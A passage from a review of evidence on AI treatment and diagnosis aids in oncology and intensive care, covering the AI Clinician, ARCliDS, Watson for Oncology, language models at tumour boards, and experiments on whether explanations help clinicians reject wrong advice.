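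Jeter and colleagues also built their own version and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while the system advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was a different model, trained only on patients who had received both treatments, and pointed out that one patient proves little. They also reported that the AI Clinician chose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237, they had given it 5 per cent of the time or less. A match in one of those 237 states multiplies a patient's weight by at least 20, and two in a row multiply it by at least 400.

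The reply also describes a simulation in which Komorowski and colleagues ran 2.5 million virtual patients through their model under the doctors' policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, and the actual figure was 22.5 per cent. The match is close, but it tests the model only on the treatments doctors chose.

The finding about matching doses may also be confounded. Patients who are easy to treat may receive standard doses and survive, while doctors may depart from those doses when a patient is deteriorating. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reported lower mortality when prescribers "followed" the system's suggestions, but no prescriber had seen a suggestion because the patients were treated years before the system existed.

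Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for use and needed prospective testing. Three of them helped write the 2019 guidelines, which tell readers to ask whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate actually depends on, and whether the policy will behave as intended on new patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a later experiment on doctors' prescribing that used the AI Clinician. But eight years after the original paper, it is hard to find a published trial in which doctors treated patients on its advice, and the claim that it would save lives is still unproven.

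### Can proven benefit stand in for an explanation?

If a good trial showed that patients live longer under a policy, a hospital might reasonably ask why it also needs an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that careful testing of accuracy should count for more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it helps. They have also had plausible explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful.

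Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that people can be justified in trusting a process they can't inspect if it reliably gives correct results. Evidence of reliability can come from technical checks, tests under changed conditions, expert knowledge and a record of successful use. They add that a reliable result is not enough for a doctor to decide what to do, since treatment also depends on what matters to the patient.

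Rudin, by contrast, would still want a model that doctors can read. Experience with sepsis alerts gives some support to both sides. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model was already in wide use when independent researchers found that it detected only 33 per cent of cases and that only 12 per cent of its alarms were correct. Hospitals had relied on a system that outsiders had not shown to be reliable, but the researchers exposed the problem by testing its performance, which is the kind of check London recommends.

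The comparison with aspirin is weaker in other respects, because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a policy's recommendations depend on local measurements. Niraula and colleagues warn that two laboratories can report quite different levels of a signalling protein from the same blood sample, and ARCliDS uses several such proteins. A trial in one hospital might therefore be weak evidence of how the system would perform in another, and doctors would have trouble predicting where it will fail without knowing which inputs matter.

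London's argument is persuasive for a system that has passed rigorous trials, although an average benefit can't show whether a particular patient is an exception. The argument does not support most current deep reinforcement learning in cancer treatment, where the only evidence is a simulation, a score like the one for ARCliDS or an off-policy estimate. These methods depend on assumptions about patients and treatments, and a clinician who cannot inspect the policy has fewer ways to notice when the assumptions are wrong.

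### A randomised trial of a black box in breast screening

Breast screening provides an example of stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the latest results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The trial had 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard reading group, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

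The researchers could not know at the time of screening which cancers the radiologists had missed, so they waited and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round, after screening did not detect them. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93 women).

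A difference of 11 women in groups this large could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses to AI support, but this is the same small difference expressed as a percentage. The evidence on detection is stronger. Screening with AI support found a larger share of the cancers than standard reading, which found 73.8 per cent (p = 0.031, according to epocrates). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises earlier results, which showed 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists.

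MASAI supports London's argument, because the researchers could measure these effects without explaining why the software gave any scan its score. However, the trial tested the software alongside radiologists, at least one of whom read every scan, so it does not show that the software would be safe alone. It also concerns detection, where many mistakes eventually become apparent, whereas a wrong dose of chemotherapy may never be identifiable as a mistake.

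### What a trial of a treatment policy would need

A trial of a treatment policy would have to follow patients through whole courses of treatment and measure survival, complications and quality of life. A rise in the system's reward would not be enough, because the reward may leave out something that matters to patients. Researchers would also have to analyze every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the oncologist later rejected the policy's advice. If they dropped those patients, the policy's group could lose the people who were hardest to treat, and confounding would return.

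The trial would also need enough disagreements. Suppose the policy and the oncologists choose the same treatment for four patients in five. For the fifth, the policy's choice lowers the chance that the cancer returns by 10 percentage points. Across all patients, the benefit is only 2 points. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

16 × p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average risk of the outcome and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. If the cancer returns in about 30 per cent of patients, a difference of 10 points needs 336 patients per group. A difference of 2 points needs 8,400 per group, or 16,800 in total. Screening programmes can recruit on that scale, but ARCliDS had complete data for only 67 lung patients.

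Researchers could randomise many fewer patients by including only those for whom the oncologist and the policy disagree. Each patient would be assigned to follow either the oncologist's choices or the policy's for the rest of treatment. The trial would need 672 such patients, whom researchers could find by screening about 3,360. This design also tests the cases that clinicians most need to know about. It would be ethical only where there is real doubt about which treatment is better, so an independent group of doctors would first have to exclude any clearly unsafe recommendation.

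Finally, the policy must not change during the trial. Niraula and colleagues designed ARCliDS so that it can keep learning from new patients after a hospital installs it. Researchers would have to switch that feature off to know what they were testing. If a hospital switched it back on afterwards, the policy would gradually change into one that no trial had tested.

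## What do oncologists do when the algorithm recommends something else?

A trial confined to disagreements would show very little if oncologists overruled the policy for most of the patients assigned to it, because both groups would then receive much the same treatment. Routine care offers almost no evidence of how oncologists respond to such disagreements. ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026) reports that there is still no approved AI tool for deciding how to treat a patient with lung cancer. The most detailed evidence on a deep reinforcement learning system that recommends doses comes from a 2025 study by Niraula and colleagues, in which clinicians chose radiation doses with and without the system, ARCliDS.

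### Choosing each dose twice

Thirteen physicians and residents from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida and Michigan Medicine completed the study. Nine of them chose doses for eight past lung cancer patients, and eight chose doses for nine past liver cancer patients. Four clinicians did both parts.

For each patient, the clinician first saw the scans, the treatment plan and the clinical details from the first part of treatment. They then entered a dose for the remaining sessions and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 5. A second page showed the usual ARCliDS screen, with the recommended dose and the TCP and NTCP curves, and the clinician entered a dose again. They could not go back to the first page, and the second page did not display their first answer.

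| | Lung | Liver |
|---|---|---|
| Doses changed | 41 of 72 (57%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |
| Share changed by each clinician | 0% to 100% | 22% to 67% |
| Changes that raised the dose | 31 of 41 | 9 of 34 |
| Correlation between the change and the distance from the recommendation | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Consistency between clinicians, alone | 0.135 | 0.163 |
| Consistency between clinicians, with ARCliDS | 0.216 | 0.264 |

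The National Cancer Institute's *Will Experts Use Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Making Cancer Treatment Decisions?* says that clinicians were more likely to adjust their decisions for lung cancer than for liver cancer. The difference is only seven decisions, though, and the two groups were mostly different people. Responses also varied within the lung group, where one clinician changed every dose and two changed none.

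Clinicians tended to change their dose more when the recommended dose was further from it. Some of this correlation would appear even if everyone had ignored the advice. Suppose the first dose, the second dose and the recommended dose were three unrelated numbers from the same range. When the first was low, the other two would usually be higher, so the clinician would seem to have moved towards the recommendation. Overall, two in three changes would appear to go towards the recommendation, and the correlation would be about 0.5. The real clinicians were not choosing at random, since they left about half their doses alone and very few of their changes went away from the recommendation. But no comparison group entered a second dose without seeing advice, so clinicians may have made some of the changes anyway.

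Clinicians also ended up closer to the recommendation when they gave it a higher trust score, with correlations of 0.59 for lung and 0.70 for liver. These correlations partly reflect how trust was scored, because two of the five points on the four-question trust scale were for agreeing with the recommended dose.

The consistency figures measure how much of the variation in doses reflects differences between patients, after adjusting for some clinicians' habit of choosing higher doses than others. For lung cancer, the figure was about 14 per cent when clinicians worked alone and 22 per cent when they had ARCliDS, so most of the variation still had nothing to do with the patient. The figures rose for both diseases, and Niraula and colleagues conclude that the system can reduce differences between physicians. But the 95% confidence interval for the lung figure with ARCliDS runs from 4 to 61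 per cent, so the size of any improvement is very uncertain. Clinicians who all see the same recommended dose will also tend to choose more similar doses, whether or not the recommendation is right.

### One clinician, two diseases

Evaluator 7, a clinician in the study by Niraula and colleagues, took part in both halves of the study and kept every original dose in the lung cases. Commenting on one patient, the clinician explained that several high-quality trials had found no benefit from raising the dose, which made it hard to have any confidence in the recommendations.

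That is an objection to a whole category of treatment, and nothing on the ARCliDS screen could resolve it. The system learned the effects of radiation from 67 lung cancer patients, all from a trial that was itself testing higher doses, and its state doesn't include the findings of other trials. The objection isn't conclusive, because a treatment can help some patients even when a trial shows no benefit on average, and systems like ARCliDS are meant to find those patients. But data from 67 patients is weak evidence that ARCliDS can find them, so the refusal seems reasonable.

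In the liver cases, the same clinician changed two of nine doses, lowering one from 7 Gy to 4 Gy per fraction, where ARCliDS had recommended 4.2 Gy. The clinician also suggested leaving out this patient's last two sessions because the TCP curve was nearly flat.

Ideally, a doctor would use such a system this way, rejecting advice that conflicts with strong evidence and accepting advice that seems to spare the patient unnecessary radiation. But the curve that seems to have persuaded the clinician came from data with almost no treatment failures, so it is poor evidence that a lower dose is safe.

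The remark also shows a limit on what the system can recommend. Its doses for the last two liver sessions start at 1 Gy, so it can never advise stopping. A lung clinician said they would rather adjust the treatment plan to changes in the patient's anatomy and leave the dose alone, an option ARCliDS can't recommend either. Both disagreements are partly about which actions the system can recommend, a list the developers fixed before training.

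Evaluator 8 also left all eight lung doses unchanged, which Niraula and colleagues interpret as disbelief in the system. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the trust scores. Evaluator 7's scores for the lung cases ranged from 1 to 5, but evaluator 8 gave the maximum of 5 every time, which was possible only by agreeing with the recommended dose. Evaluator 8's own doses may already have been close to the recommendations, or this clinician may have clicked through the questions quickly.

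### Following the curves instead of the recommendation

Some clinicians ignored the recommended dose but used the curves shown beside it. They looked at how TCP and NTCP changed with dose and chose their own dose, often to lower the risk of complications. Niraula and colleagues infer this partly from written comments and partly from cases in which a clinician's first dose already matched the recommendation but the clinician changed it anyway.

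A doctor might accept ARCliDS's predictions but choose a different dose because they disagree with its reward. Suppose the system recommends 3 Gy for a hypothetical lung patient, with a TCP of 0.76 and an NTCP of 0.16. At 2.6 Gy, the estimates are 0.72 and 0.12. Both doses earn the same bonus points, but the basic reward, TCP × (1 − NTCP), is 0.638 at 3 Gy and 0.634 at 2.6 Gy, so the system recommends the higher dose. If the patient already has weak lungs, the doctor might prefer 2.6 Gy, accepting a four percentage point lower chance of tumour control to reduce the risk of lung inflammation by the same amount.

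For that reason, the curves may be more useful to an oncologist than the recommendation. They leave the doctor and patient to weigh benefit against harm. However, a doctor who uses them still depends on the outcome model, including any errors in its slopes. This is some cause for concern, because in both diseases the clinicians mostly changed doses in the direction that the flatter curve suggested would do little harm. Three-quarters of the changed lung doses went up, and the lung model showed complications rising very little with dose, while three-quarters of the changed liver doses went down, and the liver model showed tumour control barely falling.

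Clinicians' confidence tended to rise when they lowered a lung dose or raised a liver dose, although the correlations were weak (−0.24 and 0.28). This was possibly because these changes often brought them back towards the standard doses of 2 Gy for lung and 10 Gy for liver. For liver patients, clinicians were clearly more confident the closer they stayed to the standard dose, and seeing the recommendation strengthened this tendency.

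The comments also show that clinicians considered harms the system does not predict. When choosing lung doses on their own, they mentioned toxicity to nearby organs nine times, especially to the oesophagus, but the NTCP in the lung model covers only pneumonitis. A clinician who lowered the recommended dose to protect the oesophagus would therefore look cautious on the ARCliDS plot, which would not show the harm avoided. The comments are limited evidence, since there were only 48 and a handful of people wrote most of them.

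### Did the changes make the doses better?

Niraula and colleagues report that AI assistance improved decisions overall. For each dose that a clinician changed, they measured the difference in TCP × (1 − NTCP) before and after the change.

| Change in score | Lung | Liver |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.0011 | +0.0059 |
| Median | −0.0011 | +0.0034 |
| Middle half of the changes | −0.0016 to +0.0022 | −0.0007 to +0.0086 |

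For lung cancer, the mean change in score was above zero, but the median was below it. At least half of the changes lowered the score, and a few larger gains pulled the mean up. The researchers treat this lopsided distribution as a sign of improvement in both diseases, but for lung patients it shows only that the gains were larger than the losses, which were at least as common.

The changes are also tiny. Even if the estimates were right, a gain of 0.0011 would mean one more patient in about 900 with a controlled tumour and no complication. The liver gain would mean one more in about 170.

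A more fundamental problem is that the TCP and NTCP in the score come from ARCliDS, and the formula is also the basic reward the system was trained to maximize. A clinician who moves towards the recommended dose will therefore tend to score better. Any error in the model's predictions of how radiation affects these patients will also carry over into the score.

The patients came from the dataset on which the researchers had trained ARCliDS. The researchers point out that the clinicians had never seen these patients and did not know their outcomes. Prior knowledge therefore could not influence the clinicians' answers, but the outcome model had already learned from these cases. The researchers acknowledge that its predictions would probably look better here than at another hospital.

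The study also reports no evidence of over-reliance, but it could hardly have found any, because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. It does show that a recommendation can change about half of clinicians' doses.

### When the decision affects a real patient

The clinicians in that study knew that nobody would receive the doses they chose. An earlier study suggests that this matters. In 2021, McIntosh and colleagues at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto compared radiotherapy plans made by an algorithm and by specialists for men with prostate cancer. The algorithm was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and did not use reinforcement learning. It had learned from 99 earlier patients and planned each new treatment by finding the most similar cases among them (Borfitz, 2021, *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*).

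Oncologists saw both plans for each patient without being told which was which, judged whether each was acceptable, and chose one. The first phase included 50 men who had already been treated, and the second included 50 men who were about to receive the plan the oncologists chose. The table combines figures from Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* with figures from a talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers, covered in UroToday's *Clinical Integration of Machine Learning for Curative-Intent Radiation Treatment*.

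| | Past patients | Patients awaiting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
| Machine plan chosen when it was the better one | 92% | 71% |

The oncologists found the machine's plans nearly as acceptable in the second phase as in the first, but chose them much less often. The patients and the number of oncologists also differed (seven oncologists in the first phase, nine in the second), which may account for some of the drop. McIntosh and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the treating doctors seeing the plans differently once patient care was at stake.

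Thomas Purdie, the senior researcher, told Borfitz that when the two plans were about equally good, doctors seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. This is a sensible explanation for close calls, but it doesn't account for the cases in the last row of the table, where the machine's plan was superior. According to *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, that superiority was based on expert review and measurements of the plans.

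The oncologists did not know whether a human or a machine had made each plan, so simple dislike of machines doesn't explain the result very well either. But they could guess, and UroToday reports that Berlin raised the possibility of bias and that doctors tended to think the better plans, which came from the machine, were made by humans.

The evidence doesn't establish that the doctors' choices were misjudgements, which is how Berlin's slides described them. A plan can look better to reviewers and on dose measurements without the patient living longer or having fewer side effects, and the published accounts include no data on either. A treating doctor may also know something about the patient that the reviewers did not.

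The reluctance may have faded with use. After the study, the hospital made machine planning routine, and UroToday reports that doctors chose the machine's plan for about 80 per cent of the next hundred or so patients. Purdie attributes this to how the hospital introduced the plans, which appeared in software the doctors already used and were described with measures they already knew.

Niraula and colleagues cite this study and expect a similar shift if clinicians use ARCliDS on current patients. The shift could be larger because the Toronto system imitated the hospital's own earlier plans, whereas ARCliDS may recommend a dose far from normal practice.

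### Watson for Oncology

Oncologists also disagreed with earlier software, such as Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Hospitals began using it commercially in 2015. Its training drew on American treatment guidelines and the specialists' experience, and it did not use reinforcement learning. It sorted the treatments for each patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

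Researchers in several countries compared Watson for Oncology's advice with the decisions of tumour boards, the meetings at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a patient's treatment. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine of these studies, with 2,463 patients in total. In the eight studies that had the necessary data, Watson labelled the board's choice "recommended" or "for consideration" for 81.5 per cent of patients. When only "recommended" treatments counted, agreement across all nine studies was 52.7 per cent.

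The higher figure favours the software, because Watson can list several acceptable treatments and so has several chances to match the board. For about 16 per cent of patients in the seven studies with a full breakdown, the board chose a treatment that Watson had advised against or had not listed.

Concordance also depended heavily on the type of cancer. By the broader definition it was about 89 per cent for breast cancer and 58 per cent for stomach cancer. It could vary even within one hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91 per cent across 250 patients in Shanghai, but 72 per cent for stage II rectal cancer.

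Many disagreements with Watson arose mostly from local conditions rather than from its assessment of the patient. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that cost was the main reason for disagreement in one Chinese review, and that regional guidelines often explained the differences in Thailand. A doctor who rejects a drug because the patient can't afford it may agree with every medical judgement behind the recommendation. A deep reinforcement learning system trained in one country could run into the same problem elsewhere unless its state and reward included cost.

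The studies that Zhou and colleagues combined measured whether Watson's treatment plan matched the board's. They did not test whether the board would have changed its plan after seeing Watson's, so they provide very little evidence about how doctors handle disagreement.

### Language models and tumour boards

Since 2025, much of this research has moved to language models. They are also a different kind of system from ARCliDS, because they draw on medical text and guidelines and have not learned a dosing policy from simulated courses of treatment. Their rates of agreement with tumour boards vary widely:

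- *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* (2025) gave 25 invented head and neck cases to a board and two models. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the board on 21 and Llama 3 on 23.
- *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) found agreement of roughly 60 to 70 per cent on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts.
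- *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026) compared two models with the same board. One agreed with it substantially, while the other was more cautious and agreed much less.

The second result looks less impressive given that the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of 107 decisions in the same study. If matching the type of treatment counted as agreement, a rule that always recommended chemotherapy would have agreed with the board 72 per cent of the time.

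*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (2026) compared the recommendations of a tumour board and ChatGPT with German guidelines in 30 cases. The two tended to depart from the guidelines in the same cases, which suggests that these patients were hard to fit into any standard rule. ChatGPT departed seriously from the guidelines in only one case where the board had followed them completely.

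Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, went further and showed the models' advice to a board deciding on real treatment. Two small models ran on an ordinary laptop inside a German hospital so that patient data did not leave it. The board discussed each of 17 patients as usual and reached a decision before seeing the models' recommendations. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model had raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged.

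The board changed one of its 17 decisions, adding an examination after the model gemma-3-12b flagged an unexpected finding on a CT scan that nobody had yet followed up. The choice of cancer treatment stayed the same in the other cases, although one model ranked the board's choice first in only six of the 17 cases and the other in only seven.

The board had good reasons to be careful. Its members reported potentially hazardous information in 27 per cent of their ratings of gemma-3-12b's advice and 17 per cent of their ratings of the other model's. In some cases a model treated a diagnostic biopsy as an operation that had failed to remove the whole tumour. In others it did not account for earlier radiotherapy recorded in the patient's documents. Specialists could catch these mistakes because the models' output included their reasoning and the facts were in the patient's file.

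Asking doctors to decide before they see the algorithm's advice protects them from being steered by it, but may also make them reluctant to reconsider. The ethics committee's rule made changes harder still, since a board could not switch to a treatment merely because the model's argument for it seemed slightly better. One change in 17 therefore probably underestimates how much such advice could influence a board that saw it earlier. The sample is also very small, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 29 per cent, and the researchers did not measure whether the extra examination helped the patient.

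### Do patients live longer when doctors and models agree?

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, studied survival using the records of 13,614 liver cancer patients in South Korea diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. They asked three language models to choose a treatment for each patient, using the guidelines in force at the time. The models, which were publicly available in March 2025, chose the treatment the patient had received in 27 to 33 per cent of cases.

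The researchers then compared survival between patients whose treatment matched the model's choice and those whose treatment did not. The table gives hazard ratios for ChatGPT-4o, where a ratio below 1 means a lower death rate among patients whose treatment matched.

| Stage | Before adjustment | After adjustment for recorded differences |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.626 | 0.743 |
| Intermediate | 1.091 | 1.008 |
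| Advanced | 2.271 | 1.650 |

No patient was treated on a model's advice, and the patients in the two groups differed in ways that affect survival. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that doctors should have followed the model in early disease and ignored it in advanced disease.

In early disease, the model often recommended surgery where doctors had chosen a less demanding treatment. It did so for 843 patients who had chemoembolization, which blocks the tumour's blood supply and delivers chemotherapy to it, and for 839 whose tumours were destroyed with heat. Patients whose treatment differed from the model's recommendation had poorer liver function on average, so many might not have tolerated an operation. They would probably have died sooner than the other patients whatever treatment they had.

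In advanced disease, the difference was reversed. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62 per cent of patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation, but in only 24 per cent of the rest. Doctors often gave chemoembolization to patients with healthier livers and less spread, who already had better prospects, whereas the model followed the guidelines and recommended drugs or supportive care.

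Adjusting for the recorded differences moved the ratios for both early and advanced disease closer to 1. Fuller records might bring them closer still, because the registry lacked the tumour's exact position, its distance from major blood vessels, and the patient's wishes. The models lacked this information too, so some of their disagreements with the doctors arose from this gap.

Yang and colleagues also compared matched patients with all patients who had received the same treatment at the same stage. The matched patients did not consistently live longer, and their survival was similar or worse for heat treatment in early disease and supportive care in advanced disease. This suggests that much of the apparent effect of agreeing with the model comes from which patients received which treatment.

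## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

The study of ARCliDS users could not show whether they had accepted bad advice, because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. In other experiments, the researchers knew which advice was wrong because the diagnosis was already established or because they had written the bad advice themselves. Some also compared advice with and without an explanation.

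### What a useful explanation would do

After seeing a useful explanation, clinicians follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. Suppose doctors have to choose between two treatments for each of 100 patients, and only one of the two is right for each patient. An algorithm recommends the right one for 80 patients. Without explanations, the doctors respond like this:

| | Followed | Rejected |
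|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 patients) | 60 | 20 |
| Advice wrong (20 patients) | 10 | 10 |

For the 10 patients in the bottom left cell, the doctors follow wrong advice, which is called *over-reliance*. For the 20 in the top right, they reject correct advice, which is called *under-reliance*. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that either can harm patients. The doctors make 70 correct decisions, 60 by following the algorithm and 10 by overruling it.

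Two kinds of explanation could improve that total.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Useful explanation | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Merely persuasive explanation | 75 | 5 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation makes doctors trust all the advice more. Since most of the advice is right, they make 10 more correct decisions, but they also follow wrong advice for 15 patients instead of 10. They would have done equally well by following the algorithm every time. If an experiment measured only accuracy, this explanation would look like a success, even though it made doctors worse at catching the algorithm's mistakes.

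Many experiments cannot distinguish the two kinds. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed clinicians only correct advice, so their result covers only the top row of the first table.

### Do explanations change doctors' doses?

The experiments closest to deep reinforcement learning in oncology come from the Imperial College London group that developed the AI Clinician sepsis system. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for 16 patients described on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical details. For others, they also saw other doctors' prescriptions, the AI Clinician's doses, or those doses with a list of the variables that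 most influenced them.

| Added information | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

These figures count a change in either direction as positive, so ordinary variation between doctors probably accounts for part of each figure. The AI recommendation had a statistically significant effect, and adding the explanation made almost no difference. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than doctors who rated them as useless. A hospital would therefore learn little about how the explanations affected prescribing by asking its doctors whether they liked them.

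The researchers suggest several reasons. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or a list of variables may be too basic an explanation. Some doctors said the listed variables made no physiological sense. A system will tend to produce explanations like that whether it has found a pattern unknown to doctors or learned something false.

Nobody knew the right doses for these patients, so the experiment could measure how far doctors' doses shifted but not whether they shifted in the right direction. In a later experiment, the same group addressed this problem by inventing recommendations that nearly any specialist would consider dangerous.

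### Deliberately unsafe doses

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin patient, working monitors, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients and chose doses for each. A screen then showed recommended doses, which the researchers had written to look like the output of a reinforcement learning system. Four recommendations were safe and two were extreme under- or overdoses. The doctors could change their own doses, and had to say whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

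Every recommendation came with four explanations of kinds that a real reinforcement learning system could supply:

- a sentence on how much higher its Q-value was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death
- the five most influential variables
- the three training cases that had influenced the recommendation most

| | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
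|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average number of times the doctor's gaze rested on the AI screen | 700 | 960 |

The doctors could clearly tell safe from unsafe advice, but they would still have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead. The paper's summary gives a higher rejection rate, 92 per cent, because it also counts doctors who asked for a second opinion without stopping the advice. That is generous, because doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40 per cent of trials before they saw any recommendation. The actor playing the nurse also urged each doctor to accept one of the unsafe recommendations, and two of the 38, both junior, gave in.

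The explanations do not seem to have alerted the doctors to unsafe advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses had worked. When the advice was unsafe, the doctors' extra attention went almost entirely to the recommended doses. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Presumably they saw that the dose was far outside the usual range and needed no further reason to reject it.

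Both papers have limits. Every doctor saw the explanations, so the results don't show how many unsafe doses the doctors would have stopped without them. With 19 doctors, the eye-tracking study was too small to rule out a moderate increase in attention to the explanations. The unsafe doses were also easy to recognise. If a radiotherapy system recommended 3 Gy per fraction to a patient who needed 2 Gy, the error would be harder to spot because 3 Gy is within the range that oncologists sometimes use.

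### Explained diagnoses of melanoma

The clearest positive result for cancer comes from explanations written in dermatologists' own terms. Chanda and colleagues built a classifier that labels a skin lesion as a melanoma or a harmless mole. It also names and outlines the visual features behind the label, such as thick branched lines. They tested it in two studies. The table gives clinicians' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles they diagnosed correctly.

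| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 116 | 76 |
| No support | 66.2% | Not tested |
| AI diagnosis alone | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| AI diagnosis with explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |

The first study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found no significant gain in accuracy from the explanations (p = 0.34). But clinicians' trust in the system rose by about 18 per cent and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent.

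Explanations increased clinicians' trust but did not help them reject wrong diagnoses. Clinicians agreed with the classifier in 77.1 per cent of cases without explanations and 79.5 per cent with them. When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63 to 67.9 per cent. The second increase could be due to chance, but if it is real, explanations increased agreement with wrong diagnoses more than with right ones. The system also displayed how certain it was, but clinicians' average trust score was almost the same for its uncertain diagnoses (6.96) as for its confident ones (6.95).

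Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant gain (p = 0.013). They suggest three reasons why the result differed from the earlier study's. The classifier was more accurate, the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image, and the screen showed only the explanation with the highest classifier confidence, instead of every feature detected, including doubtful ones. The last change is easy to copy, and one good reason could plausibly help more than a list of uncertain ones.

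The gain was small, at 0.29 standard deviations. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points is less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them saw the images first without explanations and later with them, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images twice. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember medical images they have seen before, though the evidence they cite comes from radiology.

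The accuracy figures also don't show which kind of explanation this was. The classifier scored 86.5 per cent on its test set, above the dermatologists' 79.9 per cent, so they could have improved just by deferring to it more. In the readings used for the eye-tracking analysis, disagreements with the classifier fell from 109 to 95 out of 753. A separate analysis of cases where the classifier was wrong, which seems to concern eye movements, found no significant difference between the two phases. The second study is good evidence that a short, checkable explanation can make dermatologists more accurate, but it doesn't show whether they became better at spotting the classifier's mistakes.

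Heat maps have done less well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight found that people understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two other kinds, but its participants were not clinicians.

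### Wrong advice on scans

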